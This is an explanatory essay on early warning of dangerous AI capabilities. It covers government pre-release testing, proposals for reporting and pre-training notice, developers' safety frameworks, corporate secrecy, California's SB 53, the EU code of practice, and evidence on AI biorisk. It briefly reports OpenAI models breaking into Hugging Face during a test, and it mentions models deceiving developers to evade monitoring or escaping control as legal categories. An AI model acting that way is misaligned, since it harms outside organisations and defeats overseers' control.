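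These scores probably understate what the models could do. They depend on how many attempts a model gets: o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, but averaged 35% on a single attempt. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the institutes had to adjust their prompts and add ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a better-optimised version might do better on many of the tests, and that users would probably find techniques the testers had not had time to try.

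It is difficult to say whether the institutes' findings differed from the developers' own accounts. The *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing as part of Anthropic's work with external experts. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) likewise says that the institutes tested a version of o1, but it omits their results, including the one on cryptography, and does not mention that the version OpenAI gave them had faulty tool use. The institutes declined to say whether either model was safe to release.

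The findings did reach people who could use them. The institutes gave their initial results to each developer before release. Staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers, read records of o1's hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were, so these agencies had more than a briefing. The public saw the results only four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. The wait probably did little harm, because the models' abilities were so close to those of existing models. But if the institutes had found something alarming, they could not have ordered the developer to delay release, and other defenders would have had to rely on the institutes or the developer to tell them privately.

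### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and designed a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where a person who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. In their version, "finders" discover a dangerous capability, "defenders" can do something about it, and a "coordinator", preferably an office in the US government, connects them.

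They illustrate the process with an imagined model that can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure:

1. The developer discovers the ability partway through training and reports it to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator sorts the report by type and urgency and sends it to CISA.
3. CISA checks the developer's evaluation itself and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model.
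4. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws across several industries so that their owners can repair them.
5. A year later a hostile country develops a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect.

The design would mainly save time spent finding the right person to inform. In 2019 OpenAI did not know whom to contact at the laboratories that had copied GPT-2, and in 2024 American developers still had no clear place to send a voluntary report. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted deadlines, which the existing arrangements lacked. They cited as a precedent a 2022 law that requires infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours.

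Fear of the consequences delays some reports. Companies worry that officials will leak their secrets, and employees may have signed non-disclosure agreements. A tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information could even break the law by receiving it. The coordinator would therefore need a secure way to receive evidence, and those who report would need legal protection. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an office handling 100 to 1,000 reports a year would need about 15 staff and $8 million annually.

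They admit that this is a large "if", because their plan assumes that adequate tests exist. Their interviewees doubted that existing tests could capture the dangers that worried them. Vague definitions could also lead companies that feared punishment for staying silent to send the coordinator too many trivial reports. A single office that collects evidence of the most dangerous AI capabilities would also be an obvious target for spies.

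The good outcome in the example also depends on the year between the report and the attack. O'Brien and colleagues say defenders can get ahead of attackers only if malicious people either don't know the capability is available or can't get a model that has it. A rival's release or a stolen copy of the model could end that period at any time. The clearinghouse warns CISA sooner, but it can't make a power company replace its equipment faster.

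### Notice before training

Belfield would start earlier, before the model exists. He observes that until recently a government might first hear of a powerful new model from the company's announcement. He proposes that before a large training run a company should share, publicly or with its government:

- when training will begin and end;
- how much computing power it will use;
- what the training data contain, including any biological sequences;
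- what the model will probably be able to do, and whether it will approach a capability threshold;
- how the company will watch for dangerous abilities during training;
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them;
- how the company will protect them and the model from theft or sabotage;
- which internal and outside teams will test the model, and how long they will have.

Officials can use several of these items to check the others. Larger training runs on more data tend to produce more capable models in fairly regular ways, so computing power, training time and dataset size should roughly fit the company's forecast of the model's abilities. If a company reported an enormous training run but predicted an unremarkable model, officials would know to ask why.

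Advance notice would mainly save preparation time. An institute that knows when training will end can reserve staff and build its tests beforehand. With o1, that might have left more of the short access period for looking for dangerous abilities. Police and national cybersecurity agencies could prepare too. Belfield expects companies to object that competitors will learn their release dates and costs, and suggests giving the most sensitive details only to governments. He thinks the extra paperwork would be minor, since companies must already know nearly all of this information before they start.

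However, OpenAI could not forecast all of GPT-4's abilities, and Belfield accepts that surprises will happen, so he asks about monitoring during training. His proposal would warn governments that a model is coming, but they would still need a second report if it turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

In an invented example, a developer spends 20 days testing a newly trained model and 10 days deciding whom to tell. The report takes another 15 days to reach the right agency, which needs 20 days to prepare its own tests and 5 to run them, so it confirms the danger 70 days after training ends. A clearinghouse with a 72-hour reporting deadline that forwards reports within a day would cut this to 49 days. Notice before training would cut it to 50 days, because the agency could prepare its tests in advance. Using both would cut it to 29 days. Neither design shortens the developer's own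 testing, which takes 20 of those 29 days.

### What developers wrote in their own policies

Developers could have adopted much of this voluntarily. After the Seoul summit, twelve published policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these policies against 65 criteria. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less on sharing information with governments and other companies.

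Google DeepMind, for example, writes that it is "aiming" to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches one of its capability thresholds and poses a "material risk to overall public safety". A model could therefore cross a threshold without the government hearing of it if the company judged the risk immaterial. Even if the company judged the risk material, it has stated only an aim and names no agency. Under the clearinghouse design, the developer would send its evidence to a known office by a fixed date, and officials would help judge how serious the risk was.

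OpenAI mentioned working with government bodies but did not specify what it would tell them, and made no commitment to alert outsiders if a model reached its "Critical" threshold. xAI weakened its policy within six months. In February 2025 it promised to notify law enforcement "immediately", but by August it had changed this to "may notify". Some developers did better. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised its government more detailed information than it would publish. Anthropic committed to notifying "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection, and to sharing signs of dangerous biological or chemical abilities with AI safety institutes. (It has since replaced that version of its policy.)

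Anthropic promised to tell the government but did not commit to a deadline. Its promise also applied only once a model needed stronger protection, whereas Belfield wants officials to hear about an approaching threshold before training starts. None of the twelve developers promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference, so a government body with access might still have to negotiate over what it could tell others.

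Stelling and colleagues caution that they graded documents, not conduct, and developers' records of giving access support that caution. Google DeepMind hedged its commitments, but it was the only developer that Politico found had given UK AISI a model before release by April 2024. Anthropic, which later wrote one of the firmest policies, had not done so by then. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly declined to let UK AISI test a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

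## 2024 to 2025: what commercial secrecy kept from outsiders

The promises of 2023 and 2024 mostly left each company to decide what it would disclose. Ordinary business contracts further restricted what staff could say and what outside testers could publish. Companies also used new models privately for months and sometimes released models without a safety report.

### Staff contracts

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and anyone who signed was forbidden to reveal that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have been there. OpenAI then released most former staff from the promise.

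The following month a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their view that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The signatories noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, and to set up a way to report those concerns anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts.

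A confidentiality clause stops a former employee from describing how a model works, which is a normal way to protect a trade secret. A non-disparagement clause also stops her from calling the company's safety report misleading, even if she reveals nothing secret. No known case links OpenAI's contracts to a particular hidden capability. But governments and the public lost a way to check the company's account against those of the few people who had seen the tests and no longer depended on the company for a salary.

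### Contracts with outside testers

Outside testers also sign confidentiality agreements. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this arrangement, so readers could allow for it, but they couldn't tell whether the approval process had changed the report.

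The best-documented limits on outside investigators date from August 2026, when the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said this left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

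Anyone testing the early-warning claim needs the answer to that question. OpenAI may well have had legal reasons for the limits, since California's attorney general was investigating the attack. It did not respond to Mission Local's request for comment. METR and Redwood had little bargaining power because no law obliged OpenAI to give them access.

### Models kept inside

In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had developed a method, known internally as Q*, that some staff considered a breakthrough. It could reportedly solve certain grade-school math problems. OpenAI released the first model based on this work, an early version of o1, in September 2024. The company had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, so the model's results improved when it used more computing power on each question.

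For those ten months, outsiders knew that OpenAI had something, but not how it worked or how capable it would become. The secrecy probably did little immediate harm to defenders, because the British and American institutes later found o1's hacking ability fairly close to that of existing models. It did more harm to people writing rules. In the same period, the European Union adopted its AI Act, which identifies the riskiest general-purpose models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Bengio and colleagues point out that such thresholds may work less well if developers can improve a model by using more computing power when it answers. OpenAI had early evidence that developers could do this while legislators were settling the threshold.

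OpenAI gave no safety reason for the ten months. When it released o1, it also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

The second case was shorter and less secret. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The company said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for many months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites the model as one of a growing number of systems well ahead of anything the public can use.

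In this case, outsiders learned at once that the model existed and how well it did in mathematics. But OpenAI published no system card, so outsiders could not tell whether the training had also made the model better at hacking or biology. The company called it a research model. That is a fair reason for not selling it, but it doesn't explain why officials should wait for its other test results.

Bengio and colleagues report that developers across the industry leave undisclosed much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results on internal tests. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. *AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that the public knows very little about how companies use models internally.

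Keeping a model internal can help with early warning if the company tells the people who need to prepare defences. AI Frontiers suggests giving security firms access while the model is still internal so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar one. But attackers may learn about the model first. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages and stole information about how its researchers design models. If spies steal a model that the company has never mentioned to its government, the officials responsible for defence may have no warning.

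### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety test results until weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Google said it considered the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

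Users could try both models, so outsiders could learn some of what the models could do. But they couldn't see the developer's own evidence, or know whether it had tested for dangerous abilities at all. The delay in publishing test results was hard to justify for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google was warning that spring that Gemini might reach Google's capability threshold for cyberattacks within the next few months. People who might have to defend against such attacks had good reason to want the results promptly.

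Even a timely report can contain too little detail to be useful. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who read OpenAI's published biology tests for the early version of o1 and could not tell whether the model met the company's definition of high risk. He doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants companies to disclose important capabilities when they notice them, because a report on release day gives nobody time to prepare.

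### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Companies withhold some information because a competitor could use it and some because an attacker could. A training method is usually a trade secret. If a model gave a tester instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, the company would have to withhold them even if it had no competitors.

Some information is both useful for judging safety and commercially sensitive. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. If a company disclosed what it filtered out, outsiders could better judge how dangerous its model is. But rivals would also learn something about the dataset, and an attacker might learn which texts to put back.

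Companies can still give such details in confidence to biosecurity officials, who are very unlikely to misuse them and can't prepare for a threat they don't know about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes that companies write a system card before using a powerful model internally, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Governments could offer energy supplies or help with security in return.

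Companies can reasonably worry more about showing officials their trade secrets, because governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and people change jobs. One person who worked on a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the state office that receives companies' confidential reports. But officials, like other defenders, can usually act on a warning about a model without knowing how the company trained it.

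### Whether competition limits secrecy

AI companies make money by selling access to their models, so a company that hides its best model for long risks losing customers to rivals. On this view, competition will soon make any important capability public, even without a law requiring it.

The olympiad case partly supports this. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have kept the achievement to itself for long. Competition eventually exposed the method behind o1 too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model of similar strength and described its training method. That was about 14 months after the Reuters report, and OpenAI had withheld its own model for ten of those months despite strong competition. That is a long delay when a new capability can spread within months.

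Competition also pushes companies to release models more than it pushes them to publish reports. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release to test further risks losing market share to a less careful competitor. A company under this pressure may release the model first and report on its safety later, as Google did.

Once models become good at AI research, competition may lead companies to keep them secret so that rivals cannot have them. AI Frontiers notes that Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its private data, that only its own staff could use. Competition probably limits how long companies hide ordinary commercial products, but it gives them little reason to disclose internal test results or let former staff criticise them.

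### California's SB 53

California tried to make some of this disclosure compulsory. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. In September 2025 he signed its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect the following January. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

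| Clause | What a large developer must do | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Explain how it sets capability thresholds and manages risks, including those from internal use | Review yearly; publish major changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | Summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
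| Internal-use summary | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | Describe any "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
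| Staff protection | Let safety staff report grave dangers and violations, and run an anonymous internal channel | At all times | The attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company |

The transparency report required by the law most directly addresses what happened in 2025. The law treats a model as deployed when a company makes it available for a third party to use, so a company could no longer excuse a late report by calling the release experimental. OpenAI could still argue that a model like GPT-4.1 fell below the computing threshold. The law also requires only summaries, which could be as uninformative as the published biology tests for o1.

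California's law would have done much less about models kept inside companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover internal use. California's definition doesn't cover it, so the law would not have required a public report on the olympiad model or the method behind o1 before release.

The internal-use summary fills part of this gap, but it covers only catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company could leave out a large advance in reasoning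 if it saw no such risk. A dangerous result from the first week of a quarter could also be nearly three months old when officials read it.

The incident clause also sets a high threshold. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and it covers theft or loss of control of a model only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

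The attack on Hugging Face showed how much the reporting rules leave out. Arnold and Llerena write in Lawfare that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. They argue that the incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI later proposed that California require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

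The staff clause makes part of OpenAI's old contract unlawful. A company may not stop an employee from reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish her for it, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If she sues and shows that the report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. But the clause protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and it doesn't cover talking to journalists. It probably wouldn't have protected an engineer who wanted to tell Congress in 2023 that reasoning models were improving unexpectedly fast.

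California's law lets companies redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had proposed a narrower rule for system cards, allowing redactions only for public safety and the safety and security of the model. Under California's rule, a company can remove a test result from its public report for purely commercial reasons, and the law doesn't expressly require the company to send the removed part to officials.

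### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires earlier notice. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will pass them. Officials may therefore hear about a model before it is finished, as Belfield recommended, but the company need not state in the notice whether the model is dangerous.

A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 sets out what companies should report after that. Signing it is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

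Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the European market. The report covers the model, the company's assessment of its risks, and the safeguards. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim version. The AI Office receives the report without commercial redactions, so a company can't use trade secrecy to keep a test result from the regulator.

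Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The cybersecurity category doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it comes closer than California's law to covering an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The public gets much less, because companies need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Companies also have to submit a model report only if they put the model on the European market, so the code would do little to reveal a model that a company used only internally in California.

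### What companies have filed

The California Office of Emergency Services' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure portal the state has set up for companies to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries. The public has no right to see either, because the law exempts them from the state's public records act. The office must publish an anonymised report on incidents every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none as filed in August 2026.

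That yearly report need not cover the internal-use summaries, although they are the most likely of California's documents to contain an early warning. The law expressly lets the office share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't expressly let the office share the summaries. It also allows access only to staff with a specific need to know. A state employee could therefore read that a private model posed a catastrophic risk and have no clear way to tell CAISI, which has the experts to check the claim.

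In August 2026, even state legislators could not say whether the system was working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She said that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, so a lack of reports could mean that nothing reportable had happened or that companies were not reporting. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents as one of the things California needed to do.

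Outsiders can at least check the documents that companies must publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking state law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. The office can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own safety plan.

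## 2025: a 2023 warning about biological weapons is tested

Developers rarely say when the dangers they warn about might arrive, which makes their warnings hard to check later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a timeframe when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He said that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. Readers can therefore check his warning against what models could do from July 2025 to July 2026.

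### The prediction and its evidence

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave three reasons why a company worried about AI should build it. One was that working at the frontier helps Anthropic to "see ahead and warn about risks, as I'm doing today".

Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that people can't get from Google or textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply it. They found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that in two to three years there would be a "substantial risk" of AI filling in all of them, unless developers added suitable safeguards.

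Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the next day, describes the study in slightly more detail. The experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of a model, using a private version without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public product. The model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers infrequently in most areas but often in others, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic thought that models already gave an attacker a small advantage over the internet alone, but it reported no experiment comparing the two and listed that comparison among the experiments it still wanted to run.

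Amodei based the date on a combination of these private results and public trends. He told the senators that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied, these rates imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. Amodei gave no formula for converting such growth into skill at biology, so the date relied largely on his judgement.

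Anthropic did not tell the public which steps the model could fill in, how often it succeeded, or how it scored on the tests the company had developed. Amodei offered a more detailed private briefing to any interested senator. He said Anthropic had recently briefed US officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results "disquieting". Withholding anything that could help an attacker was sensible, but a score without the questions would probably have revealed little, and it would have let outsiders see how quickly later models improved.

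### Two early studies find little effect

In January 2024 two other organisations published the kind of comparison that Anthropic had wanted. The first was the research organisation RAND, which published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). According to Walsh (2024), 15 teams of three people played attackers, and each wrote plans for one of four scenarios. All the teams could use the internet, and in each scenario two teams also had a chatbot, a different one for each. RAND found that the existing models did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

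Walsh thought RAND's press release might overstate this result, because the study tested only planning. The study also had so few teams in each scenario that differences in ability between teams could easily have hidden a moderate effect.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Each person completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI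 noted that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

These results fit Amodei's testimony reasonably well, since Anthropic had said that the effect in 2023 was probably small, but they would fit a prediction of no future danger equally well. OpenAI's result came too late to warn about GPT-4, which the public had been using for ten months, but it was useful as a baseline for later models.

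### Models outscore virologists

By spring 2025, outsiders had good evidence that models' knowledge had improved greatly. Researchers, mainly from the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, the test measures how well a model troubleshoots complex laboratory procedures. Time reported that virologists with doctorates scored 22.1% on average in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

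The virologists' score looks low partly because the marking is strict. Each question contains several statements, and a test-taker must pick all the correct ones and no others. In a hypothetical test with five statements per question, an expert who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the rest, would get about 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵). A model that judged 85% of statements correctly would get about 44%. A score twice as high can therefore reflect a smaller, though still important, difference in knowledge.

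*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks. The best score on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) more than quadrupled over that period. Justen could therefore measure much of the improvement that Amodei had predicted, without having to build a frontier model. Anthropic also used VCT, and found that Claude went from scoring below the experts to scoring well above them within a year.

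Some outsiders drew a stronger conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. This differed sharply from RAND's finding a year earlier. But examples of good advice from a model don't show that an untrained person could follow it.

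### Stronger safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. These include automatic filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous information. The company said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological and similar weapons.

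Earlier that year, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some help with weapons-related tasks, but that even the best plan by a user contained mistakes that would have made it fail. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran another small trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

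The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. The corresponding ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53. Every participant still made critical errors.

In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic compares this and other results with thresholds it had set:

| Test | Opus 4's result | Anthropic's threshold |
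|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.53 times the control score | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant extra risk from 5 |
| First long virology task | 0.83 | Reassuring below 0.50; concerning above 0.80 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | The same |
| VCT | Above the experts' average | 22.1%, the experts' average |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
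| Four public biology tests | Human level on three | Human level on all four |

The planning trial's result was below Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk, but the company considered it too close to the limit to be reassuring. That was reasonable for such a small trial. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, just over the limit. The upper threshold, a ratio of 5, was badly matched to the trial because no model could have reached it. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4.

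The other results were mixed. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already outscored the experts on VCT, so that test could no longer show whether Opus 4 had crossed a new threshold. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results from the public but gave its full assessment to the outside organisations that tested the model.

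Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that people with Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than those with Google or earlier models (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). This description fairly summarized the scores but didn't mention that every plan had critical failures.

In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a web browser and other tools. OpenAI defined "High" capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent* system card says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, but OpenAI applied the "High" safeguards anyway. It was still treating new models as "High" in biology a year later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*.

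The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the developers' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic's precautions were largely justified because the danger was plausible. Epoch thought resolving the question would probably require trials in which people did physical laboratory work.

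### Novices in a laboratory

Anthropic had run a very small trial of this kind in 2024. Eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign that Claude helped. But both groups did surprisingly well, which made Anthropic doubt that a lack of hands-on experience would stop novices as reliably as many people assumed.

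The company then helped pay for a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of making a virus. The researchers registered their main comparison in advance, and the staff who assessed the work did not know which group had produced it.

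The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The single task with the result most favourable to AI was growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the work. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

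Far fewer people completed all three core tasks than the researchers expected, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on the main measure. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of people without AI succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If AI had raised the rate to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the difference about one time in four.

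Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices can do such a task using the internet, the estimate implies that about 28% could do it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. AI could therefore have done anything from slightly hindering novices to helping them a great deal, although the analysis gave an 86% probability that it helped.

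The upper end of the interval is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable for Opus 4. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two numbers measure different things. Anthropic's threshold applied to the whole route to a weapon, and small improvements on several tasks could add up.

The trial is good evidence that ordinary use of mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent in a laboratory. It also suggests why the models' high test scores didn't lead to success there. VCT's questions come from experts who already know what to ask, whereas novices struggled to get correct answers from the models and to recognise wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

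The study can't show what experts could achieve with AI, or novices with much more practice. The researchers also made the work easier than a real attempt by providing a working laboratory, leaving out the problem of acquiring materials, and simplifying some tasks. But participants could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone else for help, which made the work harder. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

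Another limitation is that the trial began a month before Amodei's window opened and ended a month after it opened. Two of the newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reached participants only in the last few weeks. The results therefore provide little evidence about the far stronger models that companies released before July 2026.

### How good was the warning?

Amodei was early to give this warning, but not the first. He told the senators that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony that March, four months before his own. OpenAI's 2024 study cites a 2022 article on the danger and several 2023 papers in which researchers got related information from models like GPT-4. Amodei mainly added a date and the claim that six months of private testing supported it.

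Amodei's warning still gave officials plenty of time. Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards 22 months after he spoke, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had been trying to save days or weeks with their clearinghouse. Governments used part of those 22 months to build institutes that could test models in biology. It is hard to know how much Amodei contributed to this, because others were also warning officials. The clearest effect was on Anthropic's own products, which it began protecting in 2023.

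He was right that models would soon know much more biology. They outscored virologists on VCT even before the period he predicted had begun. The evidence for the more serious part of his prediction is much weaker. None of these studies shows AI helping novices complete the whole process when they could not have done so without it. In Anthropic's trial, even the people with Opus 4 made critical mistakes, and in the laboratory trial, AI had no clear effect on the main measure.

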